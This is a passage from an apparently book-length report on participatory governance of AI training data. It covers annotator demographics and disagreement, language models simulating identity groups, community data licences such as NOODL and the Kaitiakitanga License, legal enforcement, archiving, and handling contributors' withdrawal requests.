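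The jurors never see the post. The model predicts how they would rate it, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The moderator also chooses the jury, so the people on it have no more power than before.

Dataset builders can let later users choose how to combine annotators' answers by storing each answer separately, along with whatever the annotator agreed to disclose. Users can then calculate a majority, a distribution or a weighted result. If the file contains only a final label, such as "harmless", they cannot recover the individual answers.

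### How much does an annotator's identity matter?

The case for weighting depends on members of a group seeing things outsiders miss. *STAR* (2024) tested this with conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into hateful or stereotyping replies. Annotators from the group under attack judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for outsiders. Many of the disagreements concerned indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. The gap was smaller for hate speech alone, at 50% against 41%, but of the two categories, only hate speech showed a statistically significant difference by itself. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) also found that annotators tended to rate hatred of their own group as more severe than others did, but the effect was mild and did not hold for every group.

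Averaged over all kinds of text, however, demographics predict very little about how people label it. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people judged whether each text was offensive. No single characteristic, such as age, gender or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

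Maurer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from four datasets of harmful language with more than 200,000 labels. They used a statistical model that shrinks weak effects towards zero, leaving only strong ones. In two datasets, no annotator characteristic had a remaining effect by itself. In the third, the only characteristic whose effect remained in two separate halves of the annotators was how much they cared about protecting the vulnerable, which is a moral attitude rather than a demographic category. In the fourth, the best predictors were whether annotators were happy to see a particular comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. This last finding is less informative than it sounds, because both questions nearly repeat the question of whether the comment is toxic.

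Maurer and colleagues also found effects that depended on the combination of text and reader. Women may rate texts as more toxic when the texts contain slurs about prostitution, and in another dataset hateful words influenced older annotators more than younger ones. This probably explains much of the conflict with *STAR*, which compared members with outsiders only on conversations that attacked the members' own group. Gender may help predict how a woman will rate a sexist insult but not how she will rate an insult to a football team, and an average over thousands of unrelated comments hides that difference.

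Statistics can also understate how much annotators' identity matters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in a set of sexism labels to the tweets themselves, leaving 8% for demographics and error. Much of that 92% is the difference between tweets that are plainly sexist and tweets that plainly are not. Identity could still matter a great deal for the tweets in between.

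It may be better to ask annotators about their experiences than their demographics. Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings of offensiveness from 0 to 4. From the text alone, its average error was 0.88. Adding either the annotators' demographics or their answers to a survey about their life online, including whether they had been the target of toxic comments, reduced the error to 0.79. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. The survey could therefore spare people from disclosing their sexuality or religion. But more than 91% of the complete profiles matched only one annotator, so the model may partly have learned individuals' rating habits, and such detailed profiles provide little anonymity.

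A project does not need insiders for every label. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends them when annotators have to apply their own idea of hatred, but accepts outsiders when strict guidelines leave little to interpretation. In that case, the people who write the guidelines make most of the judgements, so members of the group need to be involved in writing them.

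### Disagreement within a group

Chance and colleagues recruited annotators only from the communities that the slurs in their study target, and these annotators disagreed with one another. The posts contained slurs for gay men, Black people or women, which some members of those communities have reclaimed, meaning that they use them among themselves with affection or pride. For each slur, six to nine annotators labelled 100 posts. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overall alpha was 0.15 for the slur for gay men, 0.06 for the slur for Black people and 0.21 for the slur for women.

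Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One annotator took a post about a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. The labels split reclaimed uses into two types, and annotators often could not tell which applied. In interviews, they traced their different views to their upbringing and their history with the words.

The samples were tiny, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that the annotators represent anyone else. No outsiders labelled the posts, so the study cannot show whether insiders agree more than outsiders would. But the annotators all came from AI networks and were probably more alike in education than their communities are. They still could not agree, so three members of a minority are unlikely to speak for the rest.

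For two of the three slurs, annotators were less inclined to report a post if they imagined that its author belonged to the group. Chance and colleagues compared their answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments. For the slur about Black people, the tool's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 when they assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. In effect, the tool scored every post as if an outsider had written it, which would lead it to flag Black users' posts too often. A tool trained on a dataset with a single "hate speech" column would do the same, since the right label depends on who is speaking.

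### Can a language model stand in for members of a group?

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies ask a language model to answer as if it were a member of a group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests how well this works, using 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

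Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also told four models to "speak from the perspective of" each identity, and collected 100 answers per identity from each source. They used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or to the outsiders' imitations.

When the question was what life is like for a member of the group, the models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of them for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border,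 whereas a real respondent would be more likely to talk about immigration.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think this happens because web text seldom identifies its author's group. When a page mentions non-binary people, its author may well not be non-binary. They suggest that white people rarely mention being white, so other people write much of the text that mentions it.

The models' answers also varied much less than those of real group members. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically chose only three of the five options on a multiple-choice scale. They often described non-binary people as struggling to get others to respect their pronouns, whereas one human participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which makes less common views even rarer in its answers.

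Two remedies helped a little. Prompting the model with a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of real members of the group. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, added some variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent before it matched the range of human answers.

The researchers ran these tests in July and August 2023, on models that are now far out of date. They predicted that newer models would have the same faults if developers trained them the same way, but did not claim this for models trained differently, for example on text linked to its authors' identities. They also found no such misportrayal in annotation tasks such as rating toxicity, where the identity in the prompt made little difference to the answers.

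More recent work on annotation is more encouraging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave language models each annotator's demographics and asked them to predict whether that person would find a text offensive. The demographics barely improved predictions for individuals. Models with no extra training were 58.7% accurate without demographics and 58.8% accurate when they had them and reasoned about their effect. But when the researchers averaged the predictions over all the annotators of a text, adding demographics reduced the squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. For models trained on human labels, it fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

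Averaging makes the improvement easier to see because it reduces the effect of individual quirks. The expected error for an average of *n* people is the model's own error plus σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variation that demographics cannot explain. Suppose σ² is 0.2 and demographics reduce the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the expected error falls from 0.23 to 0.22, or about 4%. For an average of 25 people, it falls from 0.038 to 0.028, or about 26%.

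The models' predictions did improve, but they were only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment does not show whether the models could describe a group's experience without oversimplifying it. Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how people in general would react, which should not depend on any one annotator's background. Researchers could check the predictions only because people had already labelled the texts.

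A model may therefore be more useful for deciding whom to ask. If it predicts that women will rate a post differently from men, a project can send that post to more women and spend less on posts that everyone is likely to judge alike. Maurer and colleagues recommend using their statistics in a similar way, by having many women of different backgrounds label texts that contain slurs against women. A model that understates how much women's views vary could still miss posts on which women disagree with one another, so the project would also need to send women some randomly chosen posts.

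## Who decides how the data may be used afterwards?

Once a dataset is finished, the organisation that collected or paid for the data usually decides who may use it and for what. It attaches a licence, a document that lets other people use the data on certain conditions. The contributors may have had no say after signing a consent form.

### What a consent form cannot foresee

Suppose a woman let a linguist record her stories in 2008 for a dictionary. The linguist would not have thought to ask her about voice cloning. If her consent form allowed "any research use", it might technically cover cloning, though she never considered it. If it allowed only the dictionary, the linguist would have to find her again for each new use, and by now she may have moved or died.

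Photographs carry the same risk. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, mention people who used image generators to create fake influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. A family that gave a charity a photograph ten years ago could not have considered that possibility.

An individual also cannot consent for everyone a record affects. A singer may be happy to share a song that her relatives consider private. Asking people as a group creates other problems. One disability organisation in Choksi and colleagues' study gathers members' consent in a WhatsApp group, where everyone sees the replies. The researchers attribute this practice to trust and transparency, but it may also make it harder for members to refuse.

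Consent forms mostly inform people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), which draws on more than 100 case studies, puts informing at the bottom of a five-level scale, below consulting, involving, collaborating with and empowering people. A project reaches the higher levels only if contributors or their representatives can decide on new uses as they come up.

### Why open release divides communities

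Open licences avoid the need to find contributors again by giving everyone permission in advance. The best known come from Creative Commons, an American non-profit. Apart from CC0, under which owners give up all their rights as far as the law allows, its licences combine four standard conditions:

- BY: users must credit the source.
- SA (share-alike): anyone who publishes an adapted version must use the same licence.
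- NC: no commercial use.
- ND (no derivatives): nobody may publish an adapted version.

Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that such licences are unfair because they treat unequal users alike. A student in Nairobi and a multinational company get the same terms, but only the company has the computers and staff to turn a speech dataset into a product within months. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, adds that the company's product may reach local people first and leave no market for a local product. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports a similar complaint made at a summit in November 2026 by the Māori technologist Amber Craig, who fears that companies will take the value of Māori data offshore and then sell Māori knowledge back to Māori.

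Other people in the same communities want open release. *Swivuriso* (2025), which describes a South African speech dataset, points out that researchers in poorer countries often struggle to access restricted data. Many speakers may simply want a phone that understands them, regardless of who makes it.

Communities do not always decide how their data may be used. Tarkowski reports Okorie's view that organisations funding African datasets typically require CC0. Okorie also found at workshops that many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them.

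Barring large companies from using the data protects the market of a local developer who would build something with it. If no local developer would, the restriction mostly delays the technology. Much of the disagreement is about which of these would happen, and the answer probably differs between languages. Okorie and Omino rely on a literature review, case studies and short stories based on discussions with African data owners, so they show how open licences can cause unfairness but not how often they do.

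### Access rules, labels and principles

Mukurtu, the software that Jo and Gebru took as a model of consent, grew out of work with the Warumungu people of central Australia, whose customs limit who may see some material. Site managers assign each item to a community and to one or more "cultural protocols", which set out who can view it. An open protocol lets anyone see the item, while a strict one limits it to approved members. If a photograph of a ceremony comes under one protocol for women and another for a family, the community can require viewers to belong to both groups or to either.

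The protocols protect an item only until someone obtains a copy, which developers normally need for training.

Traditional Knowledge Labels are for material that a community may not control, such as old recordings in a museum. The organisation Local Contexts provides a set of labels, and each community writes its own text for them. A community can use different labels to name the people a song comes from, or to say that it belongs to a particular season, that only women should hear it, or that nobody should sell it. The Library of Congress displays labels from the Passamaquoddy, a people of Maine and New Brunswick, beside wax-cylinder recordings made in 1890. The labels have no legal force, but they can inform people who would respect a custom if they knew about it. A program that scrapes the recordings will probably discard the labels.

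The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 in response to the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not specify who should benefit. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The second principle is the most demanding because under it Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. The principles are binding only if a law, a funder or a contract adopts them. A university that adopted them could, for example, refuse to approve a project that had no agreement with the people concerned.

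Some Indigenous and Deaf communities write their own ethical guidelines and licences. McMillan-Major (2023) analysed examples from around the world in *Language Dataset Documentation Design* and used the results to design C3DAR, a toolkit meant to get researchers and communities to discuss a language dataset during planning, when the community can still change what the researchers collect.

### Trusts and cooperatives

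Consent forms and licences fix the terms at the start. A trust or cooperative can answer new questions later.

In a data trust, a trustee manages data for a group of beneficiaries and has a duty to act in their interests. If a company asked for the 2008 recordings to build a cloned voice, the trustee could refuse, charge a fee or consult the speakers. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together how it may be used, usually by voting.

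Both can bind outsiders through contracts, but they need money, legal advice and people willing to attend meetings. Choksi and colleagues note that people in Europe cannot currently transfer some of their data protection rights to a trustee, including the right to have data erased. They also cite research from South Africa, where data protection authorities are short of resources and communities often rely on customary procedures instead. A formal trust there could give more power to people who already have it.

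### Three community licences

#### The kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, named its licence after the Māori word for guardianship. Its article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* connects guardianship with data sovereignty, the idea that a people should control data about themselves.

Under the Kaitiakitanga License, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of recordings shared through its Rongo app. It may use them to improve its speech recognition and pronunciation models, but promises to keep to Māori values and the goal of promoting the language. The licence also bars using Kaituhi, its transcription tool, to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a competitor could run recordings through the tool and train a model on the transcripts. When other people ask for access, Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*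 gives priority to Indigenous communities and those committed to supporting their languages.

Te Hiku calls this a "living license" that will change over time. Te Hiku can therefore respond to unforeseen uses, but licensees cannot be sure which terms will apply to them in a few years.

#### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Okorie, Omino and their colleagues designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, for African datasets. It lets people in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, use and adapt the data for free. Users in high-income countries must first give the dataset's owners a benefit of the owners' choice, such as payment, computing time, training or a role in the project.

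*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that helped develop the licence, explains the other conditions. Users must credit the source and share adapted versions on the same or similar terms. Before sending data to someone in a richer country, they must check where the recipient is. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days. If a country becomes too rich to qualify, its users have five years to adjust.

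A user's country is a rough measure of its power. Tarkowski points out that China counts as a developing country, so its AI companies owe nothing. A multinational may also have subsidiaries in both tiers. Even informed readers disagree about what the licence allows. CIPIT writes that the licence limits where users in developing countries can sell what they make, while Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use.

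By April 2026 NOODL covered one dataset, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence at workshops. Tarkowski considers the licence an important experiment but says its benefit-sharing rules need more detail and examples. The Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned his report, runs projects that supported the licence's development.

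#### The Esethu Framework

In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) took a simpler legal route. They released ten hours of isiXhosa speech, read by eight people, under the standard Creative Commons BY-NC-SA licence, which allows research and other non-commercial use. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the data's owners waive for African businesses. A business counts as African if it is registered and based in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The owners' own contract requires them to spend all commercial income on new data in isiXhosa or another African language.

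Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% each quarter. At the original cost per hour, that income would pay for 0.1 hours a month at first and about 1.6 hours over the whole year. The projection must therefore depend on much cheaper recordings or on income that they do not explain.

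The table compares the legal force of these instruments.

| Instrument | How it influences users | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Mukurtu protocols | Software withholds the item | None by themselves |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | A notice explains the custom | None |
| CARE principles | Institutions adopt them as policy | Only through a law or contract |
| Data trust | The trustee decides who gets access | Binds the trustee, and users through contracts |
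| Data cooperative | Members decide who gets access | Binds the cooperative under its own rules, and users through contracts |
| Community licence | The user gets permission on conditions | Binds users who need that permission or have agreed to the terms |

### Three disability organisations write their own licences

Choksi and colleagues tested whether organisations without lawyers could write such terms. They worked with three groups representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments. In an earlier project, each group had put together 400 annotated photographs showing how its members wanted image generators to portray them. The organisations received funding under a contract that included a request to make the finished datasets open.

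The researchers first interviewed each organisation's project lead for about 90 minutes. They found that the organisations' past problems shaped their attitudes to sharing data. A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments had dealt with a contractor who contacted children's families directly and confused the parents. It now requires all its members to learn about the rights of children and disabled people. A large dwarfism organisation had lost members' goodwill over public statements on politics, and its leader worried about leading the community astray.

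All three leads then attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright and licences. In one exercise, they imagined their dataset as a library and set rules for borrowing from it. In other exercises, they thought of unexpected ways people might reuse the pictures and debated cases such as a company using them to make assistive products.

Finally, each lead spent an hour with a researcher filling in a worksheet. The leads chose either CC0 or CC BY-SA as a base and added their own clauses on credit, permitted uses, prohibited uses and values. All three chose CC BY-SA because they associated credit and share-alike with community ownership.

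| Organisation | What it allows | What it prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| First (Kenya, visual impairment) | Research, AI training and testing, accessibility, inclusive representation, socially beneficial products; copying and sharing with credit | Remixing or modifying; defamation; pornography; surveillance; claiming exclusive ownership of derivatives; use without credit |
| Second | Media, research, education and AI development; it was still considering commercial use | Defamation; pornography; surveillance, including face recognition and police or military use; stigmatising content; discriminatory profiling; privacy violations; re-identifying people |
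| Third (dwarfism) | Fair inclusion in portrayals of disability and diversity | Use in the media or by for-profit organisations; any pharmaceutical use, including medical research; entertainment such as wrestling, circuses and demeaning costumed characters |

These clauses reflect knowledge that no standard licence would contain. The third organisation has long refused to let drug companies use its material to market treatments for dwarfism, and its licence includes the statement that its members "do not wish to be altered or changed". The first organisation might accept a photograph in a newspaper but opposed circulation on social media, where people had turned pictures of disabled people into jokes. The second was open to more uses, provided they supported values such as disability justice and respectful representation.

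The leads had trouble with some of the terms, including how copying, sharing, remixing and modifying differ, until the researcher gave examples. Afterwards, they all agreed that the activity had improved their understanding. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because only three people took part and the researchers who taught them also assessed the results. Nobody has yet tested the licences in practice, and ordinary members did not write them.

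The choice of CC BY-SA is also weaker evidence of the organisations' preferences than it seems, because the alternative was to give up all control and the contract already favoured open release. The first organisation's ban on modification resembles the standard NoDerivatives (ND) condition, and the third's ban on for-profit use resembles NonCommercial (NC), but the worksheet did not offer a base licence with either.

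The leads doubted that people would obey their terms. The Kenyan lead asked whether the rules were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and whether the owner or Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing datasets, was responsible for monitoring. The lead also worried that broad categories could permit harmful uses or exclude good ones. The dwarfism organisation's lead feared that people would still use the pictures inappropriately. The leads took some comfort in the fact that Hugging Face users are familiar with licences, but people can still ignore a licence they understand. The leads also asked how their terms would apply in other countries.

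### Can a community enforce its terms?

Okorie and Omino quote an old English judgment, *Thomas v Sorrell*, under which a licence "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful". A licence's conditions therefore matter only if the user needed permission.

#### What the community owns

Copyright covers original works such as photographs, stories and translations. It does not cover a language, and many traditional songs and tales are too old to be protected. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs first to the photographer or their employer, not to the person in the picture. A disability organisation that holds 400 images can therefore license them only if it has acquired the rights.

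Other laws may help. Okorie and Omino list data protection, contracts and confidentiality among the possible grounds for a data licence. Data protection law may be particularly useful for recognisable faces, since it protects the person pictured. The Kenyan organisation considered Kenya's Data Protection Act when it chose its clauses. However, such laws mostly give rights to individuals and barely address a community's shared interest in its language or reputation.

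#### Extra clauses on a Creative Commons licence

The worksheet describes CC BY-SA as allowing remixing and commercial use. The Kenyan organisation then prohibited remixing, and the dwarfism organisation prohibited use by for-profit bodies. A company could quote the first part of either licence in its defence. It might lose, because a court could decide that the specific clause overrides the general one, but the community would have to pay to argue the case.

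Copyright owners can set whatever conditions they like, but adding clauses to CC BY-SA creates a custom licence, and calling it CC BY-SA is misleading. Creative Commons does not let people use its name for altered versions of its licences. If a website lists a dataset as "CC BY-SA", most users may also not see the added clauses.

Share-alike terms can also conflict with the added restrictions. Someone who combines the photographs with ordinary CC BY-SA pictures must publish any adaptation of those pictures without extra restrictions, but the community's licence requires them to keep its restrictions. The Esethu Framework avoids this conflict between base and added terms because it leaves its Creative Commons licence unchanged and uses a separate agreement only to give paying users additional permission.

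#### What the courts have said about training

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books could be fair use, an American exception to copyright. The judge in the case against Anthropic did not extend this to the pirated books the company kept in a permanent library. In the case against Meta, the judge said the authors had produced too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books, and that others might win with better evidence.

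If training is fair use, a developer does not need a licence for it, and a clause against commercial or pharmaceutical use may have no effect under copyright. The Esethu Framework depends on income from training licences, but both judges also refused to count the loss of such fees as harm to the authors' market.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used to train it. Both judgments came from courts of first instance, so higher courts could overturn them. European Union law lets research organisations mine works they can lawfully access, whatever the licence says, but owners can opt out of commercial mining.

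Communities would have a stronger legal position if users had to accept a contract before downloading the data. A contract can bind the person who accepted it even when copyright does not, although American courts sometimes reject contract claims that merely duplicate copyright. A contract usually cannot bind someone who gets the data from another user.

#### How anyone would notice

A community first has to find out that someone has broken the terms. Many developers do not publish lists of their training data. If the 400 photographs from one of the organisations ended up in a collection of four billion images, they would make up one ten-millionth of it, and their effect on the model's output would probably be too small to notice.

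As a precaution, dataset owners can require people to request access on Hugging Face, which creates a record of who has the files. They can also plant markers, such as an invented proverb that appears nowhere else. A model that completes the proverb was almost certainly trained on the dataset or a copy of it. A model that doesn't may still have been trained on it, since models memorise only some of their training data.

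Even with proof, a small organisation may not be able to afford a lawsuit abroad. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that owners using standard open licences already find it hard to prove damages. Owners using NOODL would also have to check users' locations and collect benefits.

### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Central Kurdish has about eight million speakers but little speech technology. In *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages*, Asadpour (2026) reviewed a release of three computer voices and 35 hours of recordings. Much of the data comes from audiobooks whose writers and narrators had allowed only non-commercial use without derivatives, and the whole release carries those terms. The software mishandles long numbers. Asadpour says the fix takes two lines of code, but that nobody outside the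 project may publish it. Researchers also cannot publish voices they have retrained to check the results or to adapt the system to other varieties of Kurdish.

Incompatible licences make small datasets harder to combine. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) audits more than twenty families of African language data and notes that nobody can publish a single dataset combining CC BY-SA material with CC BY-NC material. Every new community licence adds another set of terms to reconcile. Users can also break a licence by accident, as with the Tanzil collection, whose label suggested that only credit was necessary although its terms included a no-derivatives clause.

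Careful developers may leave out restricted data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch project that treats a language model as a possible derivative of its training texts and therefore excludes everything with a non-commercial (NC) condition. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large English-language corpus, accepts only licences that meet a strict definition of openness, which rules out limits on who may use the data and for what purpose. A language whose data carries such limits could therefore be missing from models built by the most scrupulous developers, while companies that ignore licences still use the data.

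But some data would never be released without restrictions, and in those cases a restricted dataset is better for researchers than none. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that translated more than 5,000 sentences of Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, but did not release them because there was no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who had made them. The Kurdish narrators might also have refused to take part on open terms.

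Requiring permission can block useful work on a very small language. The only person willing to build a spellchecker may be a student abroad, and the organisation that grants permission may have lost its funding and stopped answering emails. A licence could name a successor to that organisation, or relax its terms if nobody replies to a request within a year.

*Swivuriso* combines an open licence with advice on responsible use, which gives up most legal control in return for easy access. Asadpour suggests different terms for recordings, transcripts, models and code. A community could then publish a spelling list freely, restrict access to recordings of its elders, and let anyone correct and share a speech model trained on those recordings. It would first have to consider whether the model could reproduce the elders' voices.

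## How are the data kept, corrected and withdrawn over time?

A licence may promise contributors that they can withdraw, but many datasets have nobody to answer the request. Researchers upload the files, publish a paper and move on, and a few years later the download link fails. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) attributes this to the expectation that a dataset's builders will pay for storage and make repairs indefinitely, even though students graduate and grants end.

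Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked for 38 datasets of faces and people. They could not find three, and two more were available only through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. None of the 38 was in a shared repository or had a permanent identifier.

### What archiving adds to an upload

An archive does five things that a one-off upload does not:

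- It names a custodian, an office that answers requests even after the dataset's builders have left.
- It numbers each version and then leaves it alone, so two researchers who cite version 2.1 have used identical files.
- It records changes, so users can see what the custodian added, corrected or removed, and why.
- It migrates files, which means converting them to newer formats before the old ones become unreadable.
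- It arranges for another institution to take over if the money runs out.

Errors can go unnoticed for a long time without numbered versions. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) describes a dataset that people had used for years before anyone discovered that several well-known versions contained different measurements for the same observations.

Migration is necessary because an undamaged file can still be useless. Before computers had a common standard for the world's scripts, many linguists typed minority languages in custom fonts, which might display the code for "@" as a letter that English lacks. Without the font, the transcript is unreadable. An archivist would convert it to Unicode, now the common standard, and keep the original in case the conversion introduced mistakes. Future users also need an explanation of the contents. Of the 172 education datasets surveyed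 in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), 62 had no data dictionary, the document that explains what each column means.

### Who should hold the files?

| Custodian | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| University or public repository | Permanent staff and storage | Contributors depend on its rules and priorities |
| Commercial platform | Cheap and easy to use, with a built-in version history | The company can change its terms or close, and its staff seldom know the contributors |
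| Consortium | Members share costs and specialists | Decisions are slow, and the richest members may dominate |
| The community | It decides on access and deletion itself | It has to find money, technicians and a second site for backups |

Commercial platforms are the most convenient choice. Hugging Face alone hosted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, was the most popular host in the survey of education datasets. The survey instead recommends Zenodo, a repository designed for long-term preservation that runs on the infrastructure of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

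A community can also combine these options. It could keep the master copy itself and store an encrypted backup at a university. If only the community has the key, the university can protect the files without being able to read them.

#### Library consortia

Groups of libraries, known as consortia, began to share services and holdings in the early twentieth century. By 2003, an international coalition of consortia had more than 170 members. Jo and Gebru write that consortia achieve economies of scale because their libraries can buy journal subscriptions together, split the cost of technology and avoid collecting the same things. A small library's unusual holdings also become easier to find.

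In the 1990s and 2000s, critics complained that consortia had created bureaucracy, needless committees and delay. Membership fees also made some members more powerful than others. Suppose nine community archives and a university want to share a digital archivist and storage that together cost $100,000 a year. If each pays $10,000, an archive with an income of $30,000 would spend a third of it. If fees depend on income, the university might pay $55,000, and if votes depend on fees, it can outvote the nine archives combined. The members could avoid this by having equal votes and sole authority over their own collections.

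#### The Wiikwemkoong data centre

Wiikwemkoong, a First Nation of about 4,000 people on an island in Lake Huron, decided to store its own files after a flood in 2022 destroyed some of its digital records. Chan (2026), in *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center*, reports that the community installed a data centre in 2025 and has been moving its information there from a Microsoft centre in Toronto. The new centre is about the size of a single-car garage and has four racks of servers. It stores videos of Anishinaabe people speaking their language, as well as health data, administrative documents and security footage.

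First Nations in Canada drew up their own principles of data governance in 1998 because outsiders often did research on them that did not benefit them. Chief Tim Ominika describes the purpose as "ownership, access, control and possession".

Because the community holds the data itself, it also bears the risk of losing them. It plans a backup centre on the mainland, but until that opens, a fire could destroy anything stored only on the island. Other Indigenous communities have sent delegations to see the project, but they will find it hard to judge whether they could afford a similar one, because the chief declined to disclose the cost.

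Local control also does not settle disagreements within a community. Since the data centre opened, staff have added 700 surveillance cameras and a fleet of drones, and Ominika acknowledged "a little bit of resistance" to the drones from residents worried about privacy. A resident who wanted footage deleted would presumably have to ask the administration that runs the cameras.

A proposed data centre in Waswanipi, a Cree community in northern Quebec, has met stronger opposition. Quinn (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*, reports that the centre's supporters think critics have misunderstood its purpose and scale. According to a campaign website, the company behind the centre is also seeking contracts with NORAD, the North American air defence command. If so, the centre might serve outside customers as well as the community.

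### Following one request to withdraw

Suppose one of the 48 speakers in the invented cannery dataset asks the team to remove her recording, two years after its release.

#### The master copy

The team has to find her recording, its transcript, every backup and any passage in which another speaker names her. This is easy if each file carries her contributor number, but hard if someone has cut the 61 hours into ten-second clips and shuffled them. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) explains that developers often lose the link between records and contributors when they process data. Without that link, they have to delete the whole dataset, guess which records to remove or do nothing.

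OriginBlame is software that keeps this link for every record. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting whole datasets removed up to 101 times as much data as necessary, while deleting individual records removed 1.3 times as much as necessary. The software can only track names that somebody noted at the start. It also marks a jointly written record for removal if any of its authors withdraws. In an oral history, if two sisters recorded a conversation together, one could have it deleted even if the other wanted to keep it. A team should therefore ask people who record together what should happen if one of them withdraws.

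The team also needs a brief note of the withdrawal, so that nobody later restores her recording from an old backup.

#### Released versions

Version 1.0 still contains her voice, and dataset builders differ in how they handle old versions. *MONET* (2026), an image dataset, keeps old versions online so that researchers can repeat earlier experiments, and applies takedowns only to the newest. Under that policy, anyone could still download her recording. Sony AI's *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, keeps old versions online unless they contain information about, or from, an annotator who has withdrawn consent.

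*SURGE* (2026), a social media dataset, applies deletions with each numbered release and publishes a running count of removal requests. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image dataset whose reviewers either restore a flagged picture or replace it with a similar one. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size, but it doesn't work for records that have no substitute, such as a particular woman's memories of a cannery.

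After the team takes down version 1.0, researchers can no longer reproduce old test scores exactly. The team could rerun the same models on data from the remaining 47 of the 48 speakers and publish the new scores beside the old ones.

#### Other people's copies

When a contributor withdraws, the dataset team can write to everyone who registered for access and ask them to delete her files, but it cannot check that they do. If people could download the dataset anonymously, the team can only post a notice, which many of them will never see.

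Retractions of scientific papers can also fail to carry over into training datasets. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a corpus of academic papers used to train language models. In 115 of 145 cases (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

#### Derived datasets

By now, somebody may have translated the transcripts or merged them into a larger dialect dataset, renaming the files and omitting the source. *DIPBox* (2026) screened more than 70 brain tumour image datasets on Hugging Face and compared a selection of them. It found identical samples in datasets with different licences, including some that were not described as derived from earlier data.

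The team can search for exact copies by comparing checksums, short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. The checksums won't match if anyone has trimmed or compressed the audio, but fingerprinting software, of the kind that identifies songs, may still recognise it. Neither method will find a translation of her words.

#### Trained models

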